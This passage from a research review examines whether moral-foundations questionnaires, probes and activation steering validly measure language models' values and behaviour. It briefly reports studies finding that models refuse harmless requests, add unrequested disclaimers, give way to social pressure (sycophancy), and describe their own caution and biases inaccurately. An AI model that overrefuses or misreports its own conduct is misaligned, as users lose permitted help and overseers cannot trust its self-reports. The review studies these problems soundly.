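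Qwen2.5-1.5B and both NorMistral models failed, with pass rates of at most 37.2 percent, not far from the rate for random answers. Yet their foundation scores looked close to the Norwegian averages. Answers that average near the middle of the scale produce a score of about 21 on every foundation, and the Norwegians averaged 21.6 on loyalty, 22.0 on authority and 20.0 on purity. The failures may partly reflect the method, since the NorMistral models tended to write prose when asked for a digit.

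The attention items work like a single reverse-keyed pair, because a careful respondent answers one low and the other high. They catch extreme bias but miss moderate bias. For example, a model that pushes every answer up by a point still passes with 2 and 6 instead of 1 and 6.

Andersen and Dichas then reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement or relevance, and converted the answers back. Qwen3-8B passed the attention check 99 percent of the time with the usual numbering but only 30 percent of the time with the reversed one, so it seems to have responded to the digits more than to their meaning. The other two models passed both ways, but their profiles changed. The table shows each model's squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian average:

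d² = (x − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's five scores, μ the Norwegian averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the Norwegians' scores. A deviation counts for less if Norwegians often differ from one another in that direction.

| Model | Usual numbering | Reversed numbering | Average of both profiles | Average, with Norwegian persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
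| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | Failed check | None | 1.81 |

Reversing the numbering halved the distance for the two models that passed both times. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which version was more accurate, so they averaged the two profiles. Under Meyer and colleagues' equation, averaging makes sense because a bias toward high digits raises the score in one version and lowers it by the same amount in the other. This assumes the bias is equally strong in both versions, and Andersen and Dichas ran each version only once.

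Gemma's scores allow a rough check on whether the bias is constant. Its care score was 34.7 with the usual numbering and 33.0 in the averaged profile, which implies a bias of about 0.3 points per item. The gap between its individualizing and binding scores was about 11 points in both profiles, as expected if the bias is constant. The Norwegians' gap was between 5 and 6 points, so Gemma does seem to separate the two groups of foundations more sharply than Norwegians do, whichever way the response scale is numbered.

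### Steering the answers

For the last column of the table, Andersen and Dichas told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian with a moderate moral outlook typical of the population. The description contained no information about the human scores. This instruction reduced the distance by 44 percent for Gemma, 62 percent for Qwen3-14B and, with the usual numbering, 77 percent for Qwen3-8B. It also raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate with the reversed numbering from about 30 to 98 percent. The three models that had failed the attention check still failed.

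The reductions are less impressive than they sound. Norwegians have an average d² of 5, one for each foundation, so Gemma was already closer to the national average than a typical Norwegian without a persona. A respondent who chose "somewhat relevant" or "slightly agree" for every item would have a d² of about 2.0, based on the published averages, standard deviations and correlations. That is roughly the same as the models with the persona. Telling a model to be moderate may simply have made its ratings less extreme. The models didn't give every item the same rating, since they would then have failed the attention check.

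Other personas gave clearer evidence that some models respond to content. Andersen and Dichas used one persona who cares most about care and fairness, and another who cares most about loyalty, authority and purity. They added up how far the scores for each group of foundations moved in the expected direction, with a maximum of 60 points. The total was 20 to 33 points for the three models that had passed the attention check, 0.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 1.8 and about 11.5 for the two NorMistral models.

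They also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal state instead of its prompt. They recorded the model's activations for a sentence about being deeply loyal to family, group and country, and for one about betraying them. The difference between the two gave a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the activations in one layer while the model answered the questionnaire. These are Gemma's scores with the usual numbering:

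| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Steering toward loyalty raised the authority and purity scores more than the loyalty score. Steering toward betrayal raised the loyalty score slightly and mostly flattened the profile, yet it brought Gemma much closer to the Norwegian average. A smaller distance from that average is therefore weak evidence that a model's morals have become more Norwegian. In the two Qwen3 models, the same steering made the five foundation scores almost identical. Andersen and Dichas used one pair of sentences at a time, always steered the same layer, and tuned the steering strength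 on a different model, so a more careful method might do better.

Putting all 32 items into one prompt, instead of asking each in a separate conversation, might have made it possible to test the factor structure. But when Andersen and Dichas tried this, the Qwen models gave no usable answers, and Gemma gave 27 with the usual numbering and 19 with the numbering reversed.

### What a repaired questionnaire would need

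The most thorough way to correct for agreement bias is to pair every item with a reverse-keyed counterpart. *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence* (2024) found that, with human respondents, scales made of such pairs had a better internal structure and predicted outcomes better. The MFQ-2 does not pair its items this way. Atari and colleagues included both virtues and vices among their draft items, but agreeing that merit should be rewarded and agreeing that cheaters should be punished both raise the proportionality score.

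Reversed items would be hard to write because the opposite of an item is not always a good measure of the opposite attitude. Someone who rejects a statement about chastity, for example, may still care about other kinds of purity. Relevance items would be even harder to reverse, because "whether or not someone was cruel" has no obvious opposite. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025), a review of research on people, reports that reversed items usually change a questionnaire's factor structure and reliability, and finds no clear consensus on whether to use them. Anyone who balanced the MFQ-30 with reversed items would have to validate it again in people before comparing people's scores with models'.

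It takes less work to keep the wording and reverse the answer labels on half the items. Meyer and colleagues suggest this but note that it is untested. Reversing the labels on every item doesn't help, because the bias then lowers all the converted answers instead of raising them. If three of a foundation's six items had reversed labels, the upward and downward biases would cancel within its score.

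*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a related method of reversing the options for half of the sampled answers to each question. In a small model playing various demographic groups, reversal shifted the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to one point on the MFQ-30. Averaging over both orders reduces that effect but requires at least two answers to every item.

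Reversing the labels corrects only for a preference for certain numbers or positions. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will choose "agree" wherever that option appears, and only reversed wording will reveal this. Neither method removes social desirability bias. A model trained to sound kind will endorse a statement that cruelty is wrong and reject one that cruelty is acceptable, so its training would produce a high care score even on a perfectly balanced questionnaire.

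## Moral foundations in models' internal representations

Response bias affects the ratings a model gives, so some researchers instead study its internal representations, the numbers it calculates while it reads a text. They look for representations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In one of the small models discussed below, the list has 2,048 entries. Researchers treat it as a vector, a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. If texts about purity tend to lie in one part of that space and comparison texts in another, the line from the second group to the first is a direction for purity. The simplest way to find it is to subtract one average from the other:

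v = (average activations for purity texts) − (average activations for comparison texts)

A linear probe is a classifier that learns the direction from labelled examples:

P(purity) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a text's activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w until purity texts get high probabilities and the other texts get low ones. The trained w is the direction. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions usually have a cosine within .05 of zero.

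The choice of comparison texts can determine whether two moral concepts look related. Suppose activations had only two entries, which averaged (3, 1) for purity texts and (1, 3) for loyalty texts. If the comparison texts average (0, 0), subtracting that average gives the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3), which have a cosine of .6. If they average (1, 1), the directions are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which have a cosine of 0.

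### Purity apart, loyalty and authority together

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to more than 200 scenes per foundation, and human experts reviewed the new scenes. Breaches of social norms served as comparison texts. The researchers calculated a direction for each foundation at every layer by subtracting averages, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

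All five directions separated moral from non-moral posts in all seven base models (the versions without post-training). Post-training strengthened the care foundation in the smaller Llama model and the purity foundation in Mistral, but weakened all five in the smallest Qwen model.

The foundations are only modestly separable, although the paper describes them as "highly separable". In the median base model, a post about authority scores higher than a non-moral post along the authority direction about 61 percent of the time. The figure for loyalty is 56 percent, and chance is 50 percent. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same posts to pick the best layer.

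They also measured how far apart posts about any two foundations lie, in units similar to standard deviations:

- Purity was far from the other four foundations in 12 of the 14 versions.
- Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14.
- Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, at distances of 0.06 to 0.27.

In the smaller Llama model after post-training, for example, purity and authority were 0.82 apart, but loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. This looks more like three clusters (care; fairness, loyalty and authority; purity) than five foundations, and the clusters split both the individualizing and the binding group. The loyalty result may be partly because the loyalty vignettes don't closely resemble Reddit posts about loyalty, since the loyalty direction was also the weakest at picking out moral posts.

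None of this contradicts the human factor models, because closeness means something different in people and in language models. Two foundations correlate in people if those who care about one also care about the other, whereas they are close in a language model if it processes texts about them similarly. For example, Americans' opinions on gun control and abortion tend to go together, but texts about the two are easy to tell apart. Purity scenes often involve bodies, sex or contamination, so their vocabulary alone could distinguish them from scenes about other foundations.

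### A shared component

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty, on three base models from the Allen Institute for AI. Two are standard models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the third activates only part of its network for each word. Claude wrote 40 pairs of sentences per foundation, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Every probe classified all its test sentences correctly at some layer, but each was tested on only 16 sentences.

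At the middle layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosines between the six directions averaged .26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The directions are distinct but partly aligned. To test whether the directions for any six concepts would be similarly aligned, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with non-moral concepts.

| Six directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
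| Non-moral concepts, each with its own matched neutral sentences | .013 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own matched neutral sentences | .26 |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral sentences | .53 |

The last row shows that a shared set of comparison texts can make unrelated concepts look similar. The moral probes do not have this problem, and their average is still 20 times that of the matched non-moral probes.

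However, the matched control is limited because its concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have little in common, whereas the six foundations are by definition all kinds of moral concern. Probes for six sports would be a fairer comparison, because they would presumably also have something in common.

The shared component may also not be specifically moral. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could be emotional charge and did not test this. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) gives reason to suspect that a direction researchers label moral partly represents good and bad in general. Cho and colleagues wrote sentences whose morality and grammaticality were almost uncorrelated in human ratings (r = .05), but in Qwen2.5 7B the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to .75. On a scale from −10 to 10,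 the model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence is grammatical. When the researchers reversed the moral direction inside the model, its ratings of what objects cost became more accurate, with the correlation rising from .20 to as much as .55.

Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence for the division into individualizing foundations (here including liberty) and binding ones. At one middle layer, the published cosine similarities average .265 for pairs of foundations in the same group and .260 for pairs in different groups. The significance test adds little, as Reblitz-Richardson points out, because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways. The theory's grouping would therefore rank first by chance one time in ten, so the test cannot reach the usual 5 percent level. The theory's grouping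 was not among the best two in any of the three models.

Loyalty and authority are close in both studies, since those two had the highest cosine similarity at that layer. The results differ for purity, which was isolated in most of the 14 versions but often clustered with care in Reblitz-Richardson's models.

### Six labels, six directions

Neither study can show how many moral foundations a model has, because both started from the theory's labels. Training probes produces one direction per label, whether there are five labels or six. It would also produce directions for distinctions that aren't moral foundations, such as whether wrongdoing happens indoors or outdoors.

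Reblitz-Richardson's own data show that finding distinct directions proves little. The six directions spanned five independent dimensions at every layer, the most the method can register. They did so even in the 1-billion-parameter model before it had learned anything, when the probes were right only 51 percent of the time.

The directions also depend on the texts used to calculate them. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated them for the larger standard model from 30 of the original vignettes. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation was only .07 (authority) to .21 (liberty). Directions for different foundations had an average cosine of .41 when they came from the same set of sentences, though at another layer. The comparison is rough, because five vignettes per foundation give noisy estimates and the .41 comes from a method that used shared neutral sentences. But it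 suggests that the source of the texts can affect a direction more than the foundation does.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in probes for five ethical frameworks, including deontology and utilitarianism. When they reworded the test scenarios but kept the meaning the same, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the original wording.

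### Tests that could reveal the number

Reblitz-Richardson looked for structure without using labels, by clustering the larger standard model's activations for moral sentences and comparing the clusters with the foundations. The best match scored .032, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, even though Claude had written the sentences to fit the six categories. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether the model's activations group moral texts by foundation, and it is negative. It doesn't support a different number of categories either, because the clusters were weak and raw activations also reflect topic and sentence structure.

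A better version would subtract the activations for each neutral sentence from those for its moral partner, which should remove much of the effect of topic. Researchers could then count the dimensions that explain more variance than those in random data, as Curry and colleagues did with people's answers. The moral sentences should come from ordinary writing that was not selected by foundation.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of separate features, also work without moral labels. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* picked the features closest to each foundation's direction and used GPT-5.1 to describe the texts that activate them. People then checked the descriptions. Many of these features respond to topics rather than moral concerns. One "authority" feature responds to job titles containing "assistant", and one "fairness" feature to the grading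 of medical evidence. The paper's feature lists for four models contain no loyalty features.

For each of the two versions of the smaller Llama model, the paper lists two purity features, one about religion and one about health or contamination. This resembles the split between religious and disgust items in people's answers, but four hand-picked features are only weak evidence that the models divide purity in the same way.

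Researchers could also build probes for rival schemes. Separate probes for disgust and religious purity would return two directions whether or not the model treats them as one concept, so the useful question is how well a probe for one works on the other. Suppose researchers train a probe to tell disgust texts from neutral ones. They then measure its accuracy on new disgust texts (A_same), religious purity texts (A_rival) and loyalty texts (A_other), each mixed with neutral ones, and calculate

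T = (A_rival − A_other) / (A_same − A_other)

A T near 1 means that the model represents the two kinds of purity as one concept, and a T near 0 means that disgust has no more in common with religious purity than with loyalty. For example, hypothetical accuracies of .95 on the disgust texts, .74 on the religious texts and .70 on the loyalty texts would give T = (.74 − .70)/(.95 − .70) = .16, which favours two concepts. Any change of subject lowers accuracy, so the researchers would also need to calculate T for an arbitrary split, such as purity texts set at home and at work, for comparison.

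Xu and colleagues measured this kind of transfer between ethical frameworks. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe for deontology was 67 percent accurate on virtue ethics, while one for commonsense morality was 51 percent accurate on justice, about the same as guessing. Nobody seems to have tested transfer between equality and proportionality. The study of 14 model versions could have looked for a split between the two, because it used the MFQ-2 to measure the effects of steering, but it averaged their scores into one for fairness.

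### Representing a value and endorsing it

A model needs the same representation of purity both to summarise a sermon and to mock one, so a clear purity direction doesn't show that the model values purity. The strongest separation in any base model was for purity, in the smallest Qwen model. Yet when other researchers gave the MFQ-30 to 15 other models, purity had the lowest average score of the five foundations.

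Steering offers some evidence that the directions affect answers. In 68 of 70 combinations of model version and foundation, adding a foundation's direction to the activations raised the matching MFQ-2 score and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion. Because the MFQ-2 has no reverse-keyed items, a direction that merely made models choose higher numbers would have the same effect.

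A further test makes that explanation less likely. The researchers steered the models from authority toward care and gave them a different values questionnaire. They corrected each set of answers for a general tendency to choose high or low numbers. Of 84 results, 64 moved in the predicted direction, though several of the scores overlap. The models' descriptions of their own politics moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 cases.

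Steering can also affect more than its target, as Andersen and Dichas found with loyalty. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) successfully steered 14 models toward personality traits, but the other traits shifted in patterns that differ from those expected in people.

Even precise steering would show only how a model answers when steered, not how much purity normally affects its answers. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing the features that only the probe relied on left the model's outputs unchanged.

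A test of endorsement has to keep the subject the same and vary the attitude toward it. Blas and colleagues accidentally showed how this can go wrong when they asked models whether a statement described them, but supplied the answer "Yes" or "No" instead of letting the models answer. Probes trained on activations from these answers separated each trait from its opposite perfectly in every case, while probes trained on the statements alone did so in only 0.6 percent of cases. They concluded that the first probes were detecting the words "Yes" and "No".

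*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) derives a direction for the assistant itself by comparing texts in the assistant's voice with matched neutral ones. This direction was nearly perpendicular to those for the moral foundations, with an average cosine of about .08. The direction probably reflects style as much as values, so the low cosine doesn't mean that the assistant is indifferent to morality.

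*Persona Perspectives* (2026) uses a more promising design. It gave eight models a liberal or a conservative persona and compared the probabilities that a morality probe assigned to the same controversial statements under each persona. A probe that detected only a statement's subject would give the same probability under both, so a consistent difference must come from the persona. Researchers could also run the probe without a persona and see which of the two the model's default character resembles. They would need to use new wordings and check that the probe wasn't just detecting political vocabulary in the prompt.

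## Whether questionnaire scores match what models do

A moral questionnaire whose scores predict behaviour could be useful even if psychologists never agree on its factors. Results for people give an idea of how strong a link to expect.

### How well moral scores predict what people do

In people, scores on moral questionnaires are only weakly linked to behavior. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) combined surveys that members of a Dutch research panel had answered over several months. One survey included six relevance items from the MFQ-30, three on care and three on fairness, which the researchers added up to a single score. Other questions asked the members what they did.

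| Behaviour | Respondents | Coefficient for the care and fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of informal care given per week | 2,320 | .03 |
| Days on which they ate chicken, out of 28 | 2,379 | .01 |
| How often they ate meat substitutes | 2,379 | .07 |

A coefficient of .07 means that people one standard deviation higher on the moral score were .07 standard deviations higher on the behaviour than others of the same gender, age and education. Only that coefficient was statistically significant, and adding the moral score raised the explained variance from 4.7 to 5.2 percent. The score also did not predict who volunteered for humanitarian, environmental or religious organisations.

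In a third sample, 1,396 people answered items from the morality-as-cooperation questionnaire and reported how closely they had followed the Dutch COVID-19 rules. The largest coefficient was .15, for fairness and social distancing.

These studies are limited because people reported their own behaviour and the MFQ-30 items used did not cover loyalty, authority or purity. The care items are about people who suffer, so eating chicken is a rather remote test of them. But earlier studies reviewed by van den Berg and colleagues found correlations of at most .2 to .3, and in the Turkish games played for real money, the total MFQ-2 score correlated at only .06 with contributions to the common pool. By human standards, a correlation of .3 between a general moral score and a particular act would be a good result.

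Van den Berg and colleagues think the reason is that several steps separate a value from an act. A person has to notice that the value is at stake, judge what it requires, decide to act on that judgment, and then manage to do it. The second step alone is enough to stop a value from predicting an act, since concern for others might lead one person to speed to hospital with a sick mother and another to keep to the limit for the sake of other drivers.

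More specific questions were better predictors. When the researchers added items on concern for animals, such as whether society has a duty to promote animal welfare, these items predicted eating meat substitutes with a coefficient of .23. Explained variance rose to 9.9 percent, and the effect of the general score almost disappeared.

### Prompts that change a donation

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* includes a behavioural test of DaVinci2. The researchers asked the model to donate to the charity Save the Children and, if it was willing, offered it a choice of five amounts from $10 to $250. They did this 20 times for each of several prompts, including those they had picked because each raised the model's score on one foundation relative to the others.

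| Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Loyalty ("You would sacrifice yourself for your country") | $144.87 |
| Purity | $112.45 |
| Fairness | $108.07 |
| Authority | $97.71 |
| Politically liberal | $95.86 |
| No prompt | $92.66 |
| Care ("You do not like to cause harm") | $88.09 |
| Politically moderate | $79.36 |
| Politically conservative | $23.93 |

The researchers conclude that questionnaire scores correlate with behaviour on other tasks, so a consistent bias in one may indicate a consistent bias in the other. The experiment doesn't show this, because they varied the prompt, and a prompt can change the questionnaire answers and the donation separately. A model prompted with a statement that it would sacrifice itself may give generously because the statement is about sacrifice, whatever its loyalty score. Testing whether default scores predict giving would require comparing many unprompted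 models, and this experiment has one.

The results for loyalty and conservatism also conflict. Among Americans, conservatives score higher on loyalty than liberals do, so if foundation scores explained the donations, the two prompts should have moved donations in the same direction. But the loyalty prompt raised the average by about $52, while the conservative prompt lowered it by about $69, usually because the model refused to give anything. The researchers suspect that the conflict comes from the model's caricature of conservatives. That is plausible, but it is another reason not to infer the donation from the label. The care prompt's result is also less odd than it looks, because a model can avoid causing harm by doing nothing.

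### Principles compared with particular cases

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) compares models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with their ratings of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. It defines hypocrisy as a conflict between the values a model endorses in the abstract and its judgments of particular acts. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave usable answers, and the paper found such a conflict in both.

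Correlations can't show whether a model is a hypocrite in this sense. With only two models, researchers would have to correlate answers across repeated runs of each, and correlation, like factor analysis, fails when answers barely vary. If a model rated every care item 5 and every scene of cruelty 4 in every run, its principles and verdicts would agree, but there would be no correlation between them because neither varied.

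A better test would rank the model's scores against people's on both the questionnaire and the vignettes. If its care score were higher than 90 percent of people's on the questionnaire but higher than only 20 percent on the vignettes, that would be a real conflict that didn't depend on random variation between runs. But both instruments collect ratings, so even this test would not show whether a model that condemns a lie in a vignette would tell one itself when it had the chance.

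### Advice on moral dilemmas

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compares different models, which avoids the problem of repeated runs. The researchers asked 16 models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, each assigned to one foundation. Some dilemmas came from an existing collection and others from Reddit posts asking for advice. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a given action, and a model's behavioural score was the share of dilemmas in which its advice supported the foundation.

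Models that scored higher on a foundation did not reliably give advice that supported it. The rank correlations were weakly positive at best, and some were negative.

The questionnaires had nevertheless passed a more traditional check, agreement with other questionnaires. Models with higher authority scores also scored higher on benevolent sexism (.43), and models with higher fairness scores scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37), much as expected from theory and human studies. Such agreement evidently doesn't guarantee that questionnaire scores match a model's other behavior.

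With 16 models, though, the study could easily miss a link as strong as the ones found in people. Even an observed correlation of zero would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.5 to .5.

The advice scores also have problems. One purity dilemma is about a family friend who rarely showers, and advice to confront her counts as support for purity. In a care dilemma, a pet dog has seriously injured a child, and advice not to put the dog down counts against care. But a model that values purity could still recommend tact, and advice to spare the dog could reflect care for the dog. Van den Berg and colleagues describe the same loose connection between values and acts. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from how the advice was scored rather than from the questionnaire.

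The study's results on racism are harder to explain away. The researchers asked models to recommend neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race, and measured how much better off the neighbourhoods suggested to white people were. Models that showed more of this bias tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire. Within a model family, larger models tended to appear less racist on the questionnaire but show more bias in their recommendations. One explanation they offer is that a blunt question about race triggers a model's safety training, while a request for housing advice does not. Something similar could happen with the MFQ-30, since it asks directly about God, chastity and gender roles.

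### A questionnaire written for models

A defender of questionnaires could reply that these tests use human traits, which may simply be the wrong ones for describing models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this reply by writing items about things that models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered 300 items 30 times each. A factor analysis of the 240 rating-scale items gave five factors, with 100 items retained:

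- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution and refusal)
- boldness (originality and opinions)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers)

Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended answers to 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of the answers on the same five qualities without relying on the models' self-reports.

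| Factor | Alpha of the self-report scale | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .97 | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | .97 | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | .94 | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .93 | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .94 | .40 | .31 | .71 |

The last column estimates what the correlation would be if neither measure contained random error:

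r_corrected = r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

The models' self-reports hardly varied between runs, so their reliability is close to 1 and nearly all of the correction for unreliability comes from the human ratings. The corrected correlation for guardedness is −.14/√.62 = −.18. This failure is the most informative because raters agreed more about which models were cautious than about any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

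Verbosity is the only partial success, and the evidence for it is weak. The confidence interval for its uncorrected correlation runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12) and was somewhat better at predicting how often it offered further help (.35). Contreras had no usable count for guardedness, because counts based on a list of refusal phrases didn't match the human ratings, and had no counts at all for deference or boldness. The negative result for those three traits therefore rests on ratings.

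The MFQ-30 scales looked excellent before anyone checked them against behaviour. Alpha was at least .93 on all five, and the loadings were almost identical when Contreras analysed the first 15 runs and the last 15 separately. But a stable factor structure is not enough to make a score valid. It shows that models which endorse one item tend to endorse certain others, and training could produce that pattern by giving each model a coherent way of describing itself, whether or not that description is accurate. Even if someone found five perfectly stable moral foundations in the answers of several hundred models, they would still have to check whether the models with high purity scores behaved differently.

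The factor structure is also less secure than the near-identical loadings suggest. Both halves of the data came from the same 25 models, whose average answers barely changed between runs, so the two analyses had to agree closely. In a harder test that left out one developer at a time, most items stayed on their factors, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. The confirmatory fit was also poor, with a CFI of .646 under ESEM. Contreras's result is therefore a clear example of high internal consistency without validity, but a slightly less clear example of a well-established factor structure without validity.

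### When self-reports did predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found conditions under which models' answers predict their behaviour. They compared the Big Five with scales based on the theory of planned behaviour, which measure attitude and intention toward one specific act. A Big Five item might ask whether respondents see themselves as cautious, while the corresponding intention item asks whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

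Eleven models answered both kinds of question and did four tasks: a card game about risk, and tests of giving in to social pressure, consistency of stated confidence, and implicit bias. The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompts, then correlated its answers with its behaviour across them. The correlations for the planned-behaviour scales are averages over the models.

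| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (honesty) | .67 | .53 |
| Social pressure (sycophancy) | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game (risk) | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

On the first three tasks, the average correlation within one conversation was .40, not far below the .47 that one review found between intentions and behaviour in people. For the Big Five, the correlation on the same tasks was at most .07. Specific questions predicted behaviour that general ones did not, as with the Dutch items about animals.

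Much of that success disappears when the questionnaire and the tasks are in separate conversations, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The questionnaire asked each model about one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just been asked about. On the social-pressure task, the questionnaire seems to have acted as an instruction. Qwen 235B's correlation over all tasks fell from .72 to −.14 in separate conversations, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive correlations. Separate conversations are the relevant test for a developer who wants to forecast behaviour in deployment, because users don't begin by giving a chatbot a questionnaire.

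A model that expressed a stronger intention to avoid implicit bias went on to show more of it, in both kinds of conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues count this reversal as consistent with their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. Someone who knows about a stable negative correlation can use it for prediction, but anyone who took the answers at face value would pick the wrong settings.

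The researchers also had the models play 30 characters. This made the planned-behaviour answers more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but it didn't restore the link to behaviour in any model that had lost it. On the confidence task, the correlation fell from .53 to .38. Playing a character can evidently make a model describe itself more consistently without changing its behaviour much.

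Kocielnik and colleagues used these correlations to test whether the conditions that change a model's questionnaire answers also change its behavior, while Contreras tested whether models with higher scores behave differently from the rest. A developer choosing between two models needs evidence like Contreras's, and one testing a new system prompt needs evidence like that of Kocielnik and colleagues.

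Nobody seems to have tried measuring moral foundations with questions about the specific situation in which a model will act. For a hospital chatbot that must respond to a family's religious wishes about a relative's body, researchers would replace the general purity items with questions about that situation, ask them in one conversation, and observe the chatbot's advice in another. Results from humans and models both suggest that this would work better than the MFQ-30, but it would lose the questionnaire's main attraction, which is that one short set of items is supposed to cover every situation.

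### Testing behaviour directly

If researchers must check a questionnaire against behaviour before trusting it, they may prefer to measure the behaviour directly, using the dilemmas or open-ended answers described above. Neither method needs a human factor model, although the dilemmas still rely on the five foundations when researchers decide which action supports a foundation such as purity.

Developers often have another language model rate the answers. Contreras had three models rate all 2,500 answers, and their ratings agreed moderately with people's (.51 on average). But on responsiveness, the tested models' self-reports correlated at .53 with the ratings from other models and at only .18 with those from people. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against automated ratings would have thought that this scale worked. The difference between these correlations is barely significant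 (p = .04), so it could be due to chance. The verbosity ratings are clearer evidence of a flaw in automated raters, because the models' ratings followed the length of an answer far more closely (.87) than people's did (.44).

To test for political leanings, a developer can send a model pairs of requests that differ only in the side they take, such as one for an essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one for an essay opposing it. Raters then compare the two essays for length, quality of argument and number of caveats. Users would notice such differences, and the results don't depend on whether the model resembles American liberals. The choice of pairs matters, though, since two requests can be worded the same way while one side has much better evidence. Refusals need a separate count, because a model that refuses both requests is also even-handed. The test also reveals little about how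 a model weighs care against loyalty when a user asks about a quarrel with a brother.

Researchers can also look for the values that models express in real conversations. This avoids the artificial test situation, but the results then depend partly on the users. Suppose that two models both appeal to care in 60 percent of conversations about health and 10 percent of those about programming. If health makes up half of the first model's conversations and a tenth of the second's, and the rest are about programming, the first appeals to care 35 percent of the time and the second 15 percent. The first appeals to care more than twice as often overall, although both behave identically on each topic. Even within one topic, a model may mention faith because the user did. Sending the same sample of real requests to both models would remove most of this difference, but it would leave out the later turns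 of the conversation, where users disagree and a model either holds its position or changes it.
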